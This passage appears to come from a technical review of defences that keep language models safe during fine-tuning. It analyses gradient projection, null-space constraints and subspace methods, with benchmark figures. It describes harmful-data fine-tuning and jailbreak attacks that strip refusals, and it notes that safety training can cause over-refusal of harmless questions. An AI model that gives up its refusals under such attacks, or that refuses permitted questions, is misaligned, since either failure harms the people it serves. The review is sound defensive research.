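SafeGrad removes one direction at a time, the safety gradient of the current batch. Zhang and colleagues built another method, SPF, on their findings about safety gradients. SPF removes the components of the task update that conflict with a low-rank subspace, which it estimates from a single safety example. They report that SPF preserved task performance and recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the fine-tuning data was adversarial.

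*SafeAnchor* (2026) uses a closely related rule for models that learn several domains in succession. For each layer, let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the safety subspace. The projected gradient is

$$\tilde g_T = (I - VV^\top)\, g_T.$$

This removes all of the task gradient that lies in the subspace, including any part that would have improved safety. SafeGrad keeps that part. Strict projection can also prevent learning in layers where the safety and task subspaces overlap. *SafeAnchor* therefore adds back a fraction $\alpha$ of what was removed. It calculates $\alpha$ from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's outputs respond to changes in the weights. The fraction falls to zero in the layers that matter most for safety.

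Zhang and colleagues prove that SPF lets the task training converge while bounding the drift in safety. How tight such a bound can be depends on how much of the safety gradient lies inside the subspace. If the subspace holds a share $s$ of the gradient's squared length, a projected step can still raise the safety loss, to first order, by as much as

$$\eta\,\sqrt{1-s}\;\|g_S\|\,\|\tilde g_T\|.$$

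In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 20 strongest patterns held 86% of the safety gradient's squared length, which leaves a remainder 37% as long as the whole gradient. If they held 95%, the remainder would be 22% as long. The bound is for the worst case, where the task gradient lines up with the remainder, and typical steps should do much better.

Projecting task updates away from more directions protects safety more broadly but somewhat reduces task performance. When all the directions come from a single refusal example, the method relies on that refusal resembling other refusals.

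#### Repair after training

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues use a single safety example in a way that takes less compute. They let the customer's training finish unchanged, then briefly fine-tune the model on one refusal, which an algorithm picked from 256 candidates. In that example, the user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the model declines and recommends following security guidelines. The extra training takes ten passes and one or two minutes of GPU time.

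For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K with 100 harmful examples, this lowered the attack success rate from 93.6% to 0% and left accuracy at 84.7%. On Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 97.0% to 17.3%, below the 23.6% measured before any fine-tuning. It also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although the service's minimum dataset size required using ten examples.

Editing gradients throughout training is justified only if it has an advantage over repairing the model afterwards, but Yi and colleagues don't compare SafeGrad with any defence of that kind. The repair in *Safety at One Shot* trains only on a refusal, which could make a model refuse innocent questions that merely sound dangerous, and none of the paper's five capability tests is designed to detect that.

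### Choosing which gradient to correct

SafeGrad always corrects the task gradient, which makes sense if the customer may be malicious. *NeuronGuard*, by Gao and colleagues, covers the case where the customer's data is ordinary but the developer wants the finished model to resist attacks after release, including attacks that switch off its safety-critical neurons. Since the task is legitimate, Gao and colleagues don't want to favour safety every time. When the gradients conflict, their method picks one at random, projects it away from the other, and adds the two together.

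*Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) describes PCGrad as working this way, although Yu and colleagues' original version projects both gradients of a conflicting pair. The table shows how much each loss falls, in multiples of the learning rate, for the running example and for a task gradient ten times as long. The safety weight is 1 throughout.

| Gradient corrected | Task, (3, 1) | Safety, (3, 1) | Task, (30, 10) | Safety, (30, 10) |
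|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 4 | 990 | rises by 5 |
| Task (SafeGrad) | 8.8 | 5 | 970 | 5 |
| Safety | 10 | 3.9 | 1,000 | rises by 5.1 |
| Both (PCGrad) | 9.8 | 4.9 | 980 | 4.9 |

Correcting one objective's gradient protects the other objective. When NeuronGuard happens to correct the safety gradient, the task loss falls as fast as it would in training on the task alone, and the safety loss can rise even more than it would with no correction. With the longer task gradient, the steps that correct the safety gradient almost cancel those that correct the task gradient, and on average the safety loss does not fall. Gao and colleagues write that their rule ensures that both objectives always make progress, but it ensures this only for the objective whose gradient it leaves unchanged.

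The full method nevertheless performed well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on SST2 reached 92% accuracy, compared with 93% without a defence. Five jailbreak methods, which disguise or alter harmful requests, succeeded at most 1% of the time, down from between 15% and 35%. Accuracy dropped more in other settings, such as Qwen on GSM8K, where it fell from 65% to 58%.

Gao and colleagues also tested the projection rule separately, a comparison missing from *SafeGrad*. Adding the two gradients without projection reduced SST2 accuracy to 59%, not far above guessing between two labels. Projecting both gradients gave 66%. Both variants were also less safe than the full method, with attack success rates on the five jailbreaks of 10–15% without projection and 6–17% with both gradients projected.

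These differences are averages over ten random seeds, so they are probably not noise, but they are hard to explain. If the cosines were as close to zero as those Yi and colleagues measured, projection would change the corrected gradient by only a few per cent. Accuracy also isn't very sensitive to the balance between the objectives, since doubling the weight on safety while keeping the projection lowered it by only three points. Gao and colleagues say they correct only one gradient to avoid shrinking the update. In the running example, however, correcting both gives a longer update than correcting one, because the gradients no longer cancel. For gradients of equal length, correcting both gives the shorter update only when the cosine is below about −0.78. Something other than the intended geometry may explain the 26-point gap between the two rules.

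Theory doesn't help much in choosing between them. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad doesn't minimise any clear objective at each step, and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex losses, whereas language model losses aren't convex. With more than two tasks, PCGrad applies its projections in random order, and its performance depends on that randomness. The paper takes this as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be the right idea.

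### How Adam can undo a projection

All of these guarantees depend on the weights moving directly against the edited gradient. Yi and colleagues' published algorithm moves them this way, but their experiments use AdamW, which averages recent gradients and rescales each entry by its recent size. If we ignore the averaging for now, the update is $Du$, where $u$ is the edited gradient and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors. Two perpendicular vectors generally stop being perpendicular when one of them is multiplied by $D$.

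In the example, the projected task gradient (2.8, 1.4) has a zero inner product with the safety gradient (−1, 2). Suppose that recent gradients have been twice as large for the second weight as for the first, so Adam halves the second entry. The projected gradient becomes (2.8, 0.7), whose inner product with the safety gradient is −1.4. A step against it raises the safety loss by 1.4 times the learning rate. With the same scaling but no projection, the rise would have been 2 times the learning rate, so projection prevents only 30% of the rise instead of all of it.

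SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient, which helps. After the same rescaling, its full update is (1.8, 1.7), and the safety loss still falls, but by 1.6 instead of 5. With the longer task gradient, the rescaled update is (27, 8) and the safety loss rises by 11. Other scaling factors would make the step safer than intended, so the projection no longer controls whether the rescaled step is more or less safe than it should be.

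Adam's running average of gradients causes a separate problem because it includes task gradients from earlier steps, each perpendicular to the safety gradient of its own batch but not to the current one. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) calls this a temporal conflict, in which the optimiser's stored history can produce an update that raises the current loss. It proposes skipping every weight for which the update and the current gradient have opposite signs. For SafeGrad, this would guarantee that an update doesn't oppose the combined gradient, but the update could still oppose the safety gradient.

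Yi and colleagues plot the cosine between the task and safety gradients before and after the projection. They present the second line, which is exactly zero, as visual proof that the conflict is gone, but the projection formula guarantees that value. A more useful plot would show the cosine between the safety gradient and the change AdamW makes to the weights.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable measure. That paper has a different aim, to stop models refusing harmless requests without weakening their refusal of harmful ones, but it too projects a gradient out of a subspace, in this case one associated with refusals. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, the leakage after AdamW's rescaling is

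$$\frac{\|P D u\|}{\|D u\| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A leakage of 0 means that the rescaled update stays out of the subspace and 1 means that it lies entirely inside.

A measurement from a related problem suggests that the leakage can be modest. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) used projection with LoRA and AdamW to stop models from learning misleading patterns in their data, then measured how much of each layer's total weight change lay along the direction the projection was meant to suppress. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest value was 0.061. The paper calls this several orders of magnitude smaller than the original component, which can't be right for the largest value, because it is only about 16 times smaller than the maximum possible.

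It is less clear whether 0.061 is small enough for safety. SafeGrad has to remove a cosine of about −0.05 when a quarter of the data is harmful. The 0.061 is for a direction within a single layer and the −0.05 is for the gradient of the whole network, but a leak of similar size could still restore much of the conflict if it pointed the wrong way.

The most direct solution is to project the optimiser's update instead of the raw gradient. *Mamba-CL* (2024), a method for training models on a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones, does this. In the example, Adam turns the original task gradient into (3, 0.5). Projecting that vector gives (2.6, 1.3), which is perpendicular to the safety gradient, and nothing rescales it afterwards.

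To use this, SafeGrad would also have to keep separate running averages for the task and safety gradients in the optimiser. Adam normally receives the two gradients already added together, and the provider wants to project only the task's part. With LoRA, the separate averages would take little extra memory because they cover only the added matrices.

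## Projecting safety updates away from general capabilities

Projection can also protect general ability during safety training. In this case, the developer usually trusts the training data. General ability is difficult to protect because it includes everything the model could already do, which no single loss measures.

Sun and colleagues treat the problem as continual learning, or training a model on one task after another without it forgetting the earlier ones. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), uses a few hundred ordinary examples to represent general ability and removes the part of each safety gradient that would change the average loss on them. CAST pursues the same goal by freezing the attention heads with the highest conflict scores.

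### How OGPSA builds a capability subspace

The developer first collects a small reference dataset for each ability worth protecting. Sun and colleagues used 200 examples from UltraFeedback for helpfulness and, for truthfulness, 200 from HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers. OGPSA computes the gradient $g^{(i)}$ of the loss on each dataset at the current weights. The span of these gradients is the capability subspace.

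Reference gradients usually overlap, so subtracting each one's share separately would remove the common part more than once. OGPSA avoids this with the Gram–Schmidt process, which turns the gradients into perpendicular unit vectors. The first vector $u_1$ is the first gradient divided by its length. For each later gradient, the process subtracts whatever lies along the directions it has already found and rescales the rest:

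$$v_k = g^{(k)} - \sum_{j<k} (g^{(k)} \cdot u_j)\, u_j, \qquad u_k = \frac{v_k}{\|v_k\|}.$$

If $v_k$ is very short, the gradient adds almost nothing new and OGPSA drops it. Each training step then uses the projected safety gradient

$$\tilde g_S = g_S - \sum_j (g_S \cdot u_j)\, u_j.$$

If the task gradient (3, 1) from the earlier example is the only reference gradient, projection changes the safety gradient from (−1, 2) to (−0.7, 2.1). To first order, a step against the projected gradient lowers the safety loss by 4.9 times the learning rate and leaves the task loss unchanged. A step against the original safety gradient would lower the safety loss by 5 times the learning rate and raise the task loss by 1 times the learning rate. Projection therefore gives up only 2% of the reduction in safety loss here.

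The reference gradients change as the weights are updated, so OGPSA recomputes them every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 steps in DPO. With 10,000 safety examples and batches of 128, three passes of SFT take about 234 steps and one pass of DPO takes about 78. OGPSA therefore computes the subspace about 8 times in an SFT run and 16 times in a DPO run.

### The steepest neutral direction

Sun and colleagues prove that OGPSA's step lowers the safety loss faster than any other step of the same length that is neutral to the references. Let $v$ be a unit vector perpendicular to every reference gradient. Split the safety gradient into a part $g_\parallel$ inside the capability subspace and a part $g_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Since $v \cdot g_\parallel = 0$, the safety loss changes along $v$ at the rate

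$$g_S \cdot v = g_\perp \cdot v \ge -\|g_\perp\|,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound is reached at $v = -g_\perp/\|g_\perp\|$, which is the direction OGPSA follows.

But restricting updates to neutral directions also rules out those that would improve the reference abilities. Like SafeAnchor's projection, OGPSA's removes the safety gradient's whole component in the subspace, helpful or not, although Sun and colleagues describe it as removing the component that would raise the reference losses. When the safety and task gradients agree, OGPSA therefore gives up progress on both objectives. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 2) and the task gradient is (3, 1). The safety gradient's inner products with itself and with the task gradient are both 5, so an ordinary safety step would lower each loss by 5 times the learning rate. OGPSA replaces the safety gradient with (−0.5, 1.5), which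 lowers the safety loss by only 2.5 times the learning rate and leaves the task loss unchanged.

This is an old problem in continual learning. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) also confines new updates to directions perpendicular to stored gradients. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) argues that such methods prevent further improvement on old tasks and work poorly when different tasks have similar inputs. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) had already offered a one-sided alternative, which changes the new gradient only if it conflicts with an old task's gradient, and then moves it to the nearest vector that conflicts with no old task's gradient. It would leave (1, 2) unchanged. Sun and colleagues don't compare OGPSA with a one-sided version, so we don't know how much useful progress OGPSA discards.

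The 2019 method also gives finer protection because it stores gradients of the model's outputs on individual examples, up to 200 per task in its experiments on handwritten digits. OGPSA averages the gradients from 200 examples into one, which holds the average reference loss steady to first order but still lets individual answers get better or worse as long as the changes cancel out.

Removing only two directions from a space of seven or eight billion dimensions has an effect, which is a little surprising. As with SafeGrad, removing a small component barely shortens the gradient, but it can still have a large effect if that component points the same way at every step while the rest of the gradient partly averages out. This explanation is untested, since Sun and colleagues leave measurements of gradient conflict to future work.

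### Results on Llama and Qwen

The main experiments trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals. For DPO, the rejected answer was the most unsafe one in the dataset. Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with three common remedies: LoRA; weight merging, which averages the parameters of the original and safety-trained models; and data mixing, which adds 10,000 UltraFeedback examples to the safety data.

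The table gives average scores after SFT followed by DPO. Safety is the mean of four tests and general ability the mean of six.

| Method | Llama, safety | Llama, general | Qwen, safety | Qwen, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| SFT then DPO | 79.7 | 43.1 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| with merging | 72.7 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| with LoRA | 80.1 | 32.8 | 89.2 | 42.9 |
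| with data mixing | 69.2 | 48.0 | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| with OGPSA | 80.0 | 47.9 | 87.8 | 55.0 |

OGPSA recovered most of the lost general ability on both models and kept nearly all of the average safety gain. Merging and data mixing preserved about as much ability but scored 7 to 15 points lower on safety than unprotected training. LoRA did badly on general ability, perhaps partly because its learning rate was 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ for full training. LoRA normally needs a higher rate, but the Llama run looks overtrained because its instruction-following score on IFEval fell from 67.3% to 16.8%.

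The averages obscure some large trade-offs between tests. The next table compares each kind of safety training with and without OGPSA. XSTest here consists of plainly unsafe questions, WildChat of toxic messages from real users, and StrongReject of harmful requests disguised using two jailbreak methods.

| Model and training | XSTest | WildChat | StrongReject | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 83.0 → 86.0 | 50.0 → 47.0 | 97.3 → 94.8 | 57.1 → 60.3 |
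| Llama, DPO | 81.0 → 95.0 | 42.8 → 38.4 | 97.7 → 85.9 | 41.2 → 63.8 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 87.0 → 91.5 | 59.4 → 45.8 | 99.9 → 94.5 | 43.3 → 57.7 |
| Qwen, SFT | 87.0 → 87.5 | 64.2 → 57.6 | 90.5 → 87.4 | 57.3 → 63.0 |
| Qwen, DPO | 87.0 → 94.5 | 41.4 → 49.4 | 63.6 → 72.6 | 63.2 → 63.4 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 92.5 → 90.5 | 65.8 → 63.6 | 95.5 → 97.1 | 51.9 → 64.0 |

Qwen after DPO shows the clearest improvement in both safety and general capabilities. All four safety scores and four of the six general scores rose, and the other two fell by less than a point. Qwen after SFT then DPO gained 12 points on IFEval with only small changes in safety. The IFEval scores are multiples of 1/541, which implies a standard error of about two points, so that gain is very unlikely to be noise.

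For Llama after DPO, the IFEval score rose by 23 points but the StrongReject score fell from 97.66 to 85.89, so a developer who cares most about jailbreaks might reasonably prefer the unprotected model. Scores on both StrongReject and WildChat also fell in the other two Llama settings and for Qwen after SFT.

The theory doesn't explain why projection improved safety on Qwen with DPO. To first order, projection can only slow the fall of the safety loss, from $\|g_S\|^2$ to $\|g_\perp\|^2$ per unit of learning rate. The better scores must come from how the training generalises to test prompts. On Qwen, OGPSA also reduced the success rate of I-GCG, an attack that optimises the prompt automatically, from 54% with ordinary DPO to 24%.

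A model can score well on all the safety tests by refusing. XSTest also contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, to check whether models refuse too often, but Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe ones. Their experiments therefore don't measure excessive refusal, a well-known side effect of safety training.

#### The aggregate score depends on SimpleQA

Sun and colleagues summarise each method by its average gain, the mean percentage change from the original model across the ten tests. OGPSA raised the average gain from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama after SFT then DPO, and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. Because each change is relative to the starting score, tests with low starting scores can affect the average heavily. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is an extreme case because Llama began at 1.90% and Qwen at 3.33%.

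Ordinary training lowered Llama's SimpleQA score to 0.28%, and OGPSA raised it to 3.28%. That difference adds 15.8 points to the average gain, more than OGPSA's whole lead. Without SimpleQA, ordinary training would be ahead, 31.4% to 28.6%. On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.8-point lead. SimpleQA has far less influence on the plain averages in the first table, and OGPSA still does well on them.

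It's also unclear what the SimpleQA scores measure. Llama scores higher with OGPSA than it did before safety training, and holding a reference loss steady wouldn't produce that gain. A model trained on thousands of refusals may start declining ordinary factual questions, which earns no credit on SimpleQA. So OGPSA may be preserving the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge. Separating the two would require counting unanswered questions.

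Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), an earlier continual learning method, is a stronger comparison. On Qwen after SFT, GPM averaged 83.6 on safety and 54.5 on general ability, compared with 83.1 and 55.7 for OGPSA. So apart from the SimpleQA score, most of the benefit over ordinary SFT in this setting doesn't depend on OGPSA's particular construction.

### Choosing the reference data

When Sun and colleagues changed the reference data in DPO on Qwen, the abilities that were protected roughly matched the domain of that data. HHH in this table is a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

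| Reference directions | SimpleQA | IFEval | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 63.22 | 87.52 |
| Helpfulness | 1.94 | 62.48 | 88.74 |
| Truthfulness | 3.17 | 61.74 | 87.54 |
| Both datasets averaged into one | 3.28 | 61.00 | 89.21 |
| Both, kept separate | 3.35 | 63.40 | 90.68 |

The truthfulness data restored performance on SimpleQA, and the helpfulness data improved performance on HHH. Keeping two directions gave the best result on all three tests, but the differences on IFEval are too small to interpret, and Sun and colleagues report no error bars. Changing the number of reference examples moved the IFEval score between 61.2 and 64.3 with no consistent trend, probably because of noise between runs.

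SFT fits the pattern less well. The truthfulness direction alone raised IFEval from 57.3 to 62.9, while the helpfulness direction raised it only to 58.0. Using 200 GSM8K maths problems as the only reference data raised SimpleQA from 0.79 to 3.44, although the problems don't involve factual recall. It also raised IFEval by 3 points and slightly improved StrongReject and WildChat, a better combined result for safety and capability than the default references gave in SFT. One possible reason for the SimpleQA gain is that factual questions and maths problems both teach the model to give a definite answer, so their gradients share a direction that opposes blanket refusal. Developers should probably choose reference data from the domains they care about, but they can't assume that each dataset protects only its own domain.

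OGPSA needs little reference data. Fifty examples per direction restored SimpleQA performance about as well as 200 did, and better than mixing in 10,000 general examples under DPO. More examples only make the average gradient less noisy, because the number of protected directions stays at two.

### Refreshing the subspace

OGPSA loses its SimpleQA gain if it computes the subspace only once. In DPO on Qwen, the score was 3.35 when OGPSA refreshed the subspace every five steps, 1.50 with a fixed subspace, and 1.57 without protection. In SFT, the score was 3.61 when OGPSA refreshed the subspace every 30 steps and 1.02 with a fixed subspace. This is probably because the reference gradients become outdated as the weights change, although the fixed subspace gave the highest MMLU score in DPO, 74.9.

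In DPO, refreshing every two steps instead of at the default interval raised StrongReject from 72.6 to 80.6 but lowered IFEval from 63.4 to 59.9. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the refresh rate only controlled how accurately OGPSA protects general ability, since more frequent updates should then help IFEval and perhaps reduce safety. Developers would therefore have to tune the interval by experiment.

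Refreshing also takes time. Ordinary SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA 2 hours 56 minutes and data mixing 4 hours 5 minutes. OGPSA processed only 11% more input tokens than SFT but took 61% longer, so most of the overhead probably comes from handling the reference vectors, which each have one entry per model weight.

### Protecting activations instead of losses

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use projection in reinforcement learning with a different definition of what to protect. Their method, NSPO, runs ordinary text through the original model and records the inputs to each weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

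$$(W + \Delta)K = WK,$$

and the layer produces the same outputs on that text as before. Since the outputs of one layer feed the next, the whole network gives unchanged answers on the reference text if every update obeys this condition. Unlike OGPSA's guarantee, this one holds for steps of any size, so NSPO computes the projection once and never refreshes it.

The set of updates with $\Delta K = 0$ is called the null space. NSPO finds it by computing the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ and keeping those with an eigenvalue of zero. Real activations rarely give exact zeros, so Niu and colleagues keep every eigenvector with an eigenvalue below 0.0005, which makes the protection approximate. The guarantee also covers only the reference text, and protection on other text depends on how closely its activations resemble those in $K$.

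Niu and colleagues used 1,000 reference examples covering common sense, maths and code. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 13.8% to 0.5% and left MMLU and GSM8K accuracy essentially unchanged. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, but the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, dropped by about 3 points. Training without projection made the models safe but damaged their general ability. Adding a KL penalty, the usual remedy in reinforcement learning, preserved that ability but lost much of the safety.

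More reference data makes NSPO more restrictive. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved and safety declined, because each new kind of activation shrinks the null space. The eigenvalue cut-off has a similar effect. A developer therefore balances safety against capability when setting the sample size and the cut-off, even though the training objective contains no explicit weight for either.

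### OrthAlign and the order of training

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assigns different preferences to perpendicular subspaces. Training usually targets harmlessness first and then helpfulness, so in practice the method protects an earlier safety update from later training.

Harmlessness training uses DPO with rank-16 LoRA and produces an update $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes it as

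$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

where each $u_i$ is a direction in the layer's output and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. OrthAlign then picks $k$ output directions that this update doesn't use, places them in the columns of $\hat U$, and multiplies every helpfulness gradient by $\hat U \hat U^\top$. Helpfulness training can change the layer's output only along those $k$ directions.

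To choose $k$, Lin and colleagues simulate the damage that later training could do. They give $k$ unused directions the average strength of the 16 used ones and measure how much a reward on the safety data falls. OrthAlign uses the largest $k$ that keeps the fall within a tolerance, which by default means keeping at least two thirds of the original reward. They measured a reward of 3.72 with the original 16 directions, 2.50 with 28 and 2.45 with 29. Two thirds of 3.72 is 2.48, so the largest acceptable $k$ is 12.

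A Llama-3 model trained with OrthAlign on SafeRLHF and then HelpSteer2, a helpfulness dataset, gave 93.8% harmless answers and had a helpfulness win rate of 65.7%. Ordinary DPO gave 71.2% and 59.2%. With UltraFeedback as the helpfulness data, harmlessness rose from 66.5% to 88.1%, but helpfulness fell from 72.3% to 69.9%.

Lin and colleagues say their method is theoretically guaranteed to eliminate conflict, but their theory doesn't support this. The theory assumes that the safety gradient lies inside a protected subspace defined by the curvature of a safety score. The algorithm instead protects the directions in which safety training moved the weights, which may span a different subspace. The main theorem also bounds how much the safety score can rise, but the concern is that it will fall.

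Their own ablation shows that perpendicular updates can interfere. Harmlessness fell from 93.8% when helpfulness training had 12 directions to 81.3% when it had 26, even though all of them were selected to be perpendicular to the safety update. Adding directions beyond 14 didn't make the model more helpful, as its win rate stayed between 63.6% and 65.8%.

The order of training also matters. In this comparison with UltraFeedback, the model did better on each objective when that objective came last. Training for harmlessness first gave 88.1% harmlessness and 71.1% helpfulness, and the reverse order gave 92.7% and 61.9%. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to order because the two averages differ by only about two points, but reversing the order lowered helpfulness by about 9 points and raised harmlessness by about 5.

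## Whether safety occupies its own subspace of the weights

SafeGrad and OGPSA compute extra gradients throughout training. It would take less computation to identify the directions in the weights that matter for safety once, before fine-tuning begins, and then constrain every update accordingly. This does little harm to performance on useful tasks only if safety occupies directions that those tasks don't need. Several papers propose defences based on this assumption and report good results. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption directly and found that the directions most affected by safety training are important for every kind of learning.

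### Safe LoRA and the alignment matrix

Meta and other developers often release two versions of a model: a base model, which only predicts text, and a chat model, which has learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract one from the other. For each weight matrix, this gives an alignment matrix,

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

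Safe LoRA subtracts a base model's weights from those of its aligned chat version to get a matrix $V$ for each layer. $V$ includes everything that changed between the two versions, so it covers conversation and instruction following as well as safety. After a customer's LoRA training, Safe LoRA multiplies the update $\Delta W$ by a second matrix built from $V$, but only in the layers where this would change the update's direction most. The method needs no safety data or further training.

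The exact version uses the standard formula for projecting onto the columns of $V$:

$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

If $V$ is square and invertible, however, this simplifies to the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues trained only the query and value matrices, which are square in Llama-2-7B, and the difference between two trained matrices is almost always invertible. Yet they report that the exact version lowered a harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. Rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix may explain the drop.

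By default, Safe LoRA uses a faster approximation, $C = VV^\top/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This multiplies each output direction by a factor instead of projecting the update. For a square matrix, the average factor equals the root-mean-square entry of $V$. If $V$ has 0.02 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the exact formula leaves an update unchanged, but $C$ multiplies the update's first row by 0.018 and its second by 0.0045. Changes to a language model's weights are usually this small or smaller, so Safe LoRA nearly deletes the update in the layers it alters.

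The results on purely harmful data fit this reading. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and applied Safe LoRA to every layer. The attack success rate fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 4.54 to 6.34. The original model scored 3.0% and 6.31.

A mixed dataset is a better test because the training also teaches a useful skill that should be kept. When the model was trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries and the same 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA removed most of the damage by altering 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. The attack success rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score dropped only from 50.7% to 49.8%, still far above the original model's 34%. The main experiments don't compare this with simply deleting the seven updates, so they don't show whether the alignment matrix contributed anything beyond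 choosing which matrices to change.

### AsFT and the penalty on everything else

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the same difference between aligned and unaligned weights, but they apply the constraint during training. If $C_d$ projects onto the alignment direction $d$, their loss is

$$L = L_T + \lambda\,\|(I - C_d)\,\Delta W\|^2.$$

The model can move freely along $d$ but pays for moving in any perpendicular direction. The default setting is $\lambda = 1$.

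Yang and colleagues justify this with the idea of a narrow "safety basin". In the three models they tested, they could move the weights 13 to 67 times farther along $d$ than along a direction learned from harmful data before safety broke down. Harmful updates also had an average cosine of only 0.0006 with $d$. From this they conclude that harm lies in the directions perpendicular to $d$.

But almost everything lies there. A cosine of 0.0006 means that less than a millionth of an update's squared length is along $d$, so the penalty covers practically the whole update. Useful updates probably have small cosines too. AsFT is then nearly the same as an ordinary penalty on moving away from the starting weights. (If the projection instead treats $d$ as a matrix for each layer, the exact formula has the same problem as in Safe LoRA and the penalty vanishes, while Safe LoRA's approximation again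 penalises nearly everything.)

Yang and colleagues argue that the low cosine isn't a coincidence, because random directions had a higher one, 0.0085. But we would expect about 0.00001 for random directions among several billion weights, and only about 0.0002 even within one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so something other than chance produced their baseline. In the comparison of distances, they found the harmful direction by training the model to be harmful, so we would expect safety to fall quickly there, and we can infer little from this about the billions of other directions perpendicular to $d$.

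On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, AsFT lowered the average harmful score over four tasks from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised average task performance from 63.1% to 65.6%. Safe LoRA reached a harmful score of 14.5% and task performance of 62.2%. When Yang and colleagues penalised movement along $d$ instead, the harmful score stayed high, which they take as evidence that the choice of direction matters. We would expect the same result from penalising any single direction, since it would leave the rest of the update untouched. A variant that penalised only directions learned from harmful data had an average harmful score of 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for AsFT. This also suggests that AsFT's strength comes from how much of the update it penalises. The obvious control is a plain penalty on the size of the update, tuned equally carefully.

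### Directions taken from activations

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes GuardSpace, a method that analyzes how the aligned model processes harmful prompts and does not use the base model. Let the columns of $X$ be a layer's inputs when the model processes these prompts. GuardSpace uses these inputs in two ways.

GuardSpace first multiplies the layer's weight matrix by $XX^\top$ and applies singular value decomposition to the product. The strongest components contribute most to the layer's output on harmful prompts, so GuardSpace treats them as safety-relevant and freezes them. It initializes the LoRA matrices $B$ and $A$ from the 128 weakest components.

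Second, it finds a projection $P$ onto the input directions that the harmful prompts don't use, so that $PX = 0$. The adapter becomes $BAP$, and with $W'$ as the frozen part of the weights,

$$(W' + BAP)X = W'X$$

whatever values $B$ and $A$ take. The layer's response to those prompts can't change. This is the same idea as NSPO, except that NSPO protects ordinary text from safety training and GuardSpace protects harmful prompts from task training. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, had already tried to protect safety features in LoRA training, and *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a similar projection of the weight updates with a constraint on activations.

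As with NSPO, the protection is only approximate in practice. Most Llama-2-7B layers take inputs with 4,096 dimensions, and the 520 prompts that GuardSpace uses for the projection supply more input vectors than that if they average even eight tokens each. Few directions, if any, will therefore be completely unused.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using GSM8K data with 10% harmful examples:

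| Adapter starts from | Null-space projection | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (ordinary LoRA) | No | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Weakest components | No | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Weakest components | Yes | 3.6 | 28.0 |

Freezing the safety-relevant components barely improved safety. This makes sense because ordinary LoRA already freezes all the original weights, and an adapter can cancel out a frozen component without changing it. Nearly all the protection came from the projection, which did not measurably reduce accuracy. Over three tasks, GuardSpace's average harmful score was 2.4%, the same as before fine-tuning, while AsFT's was 8.1%.

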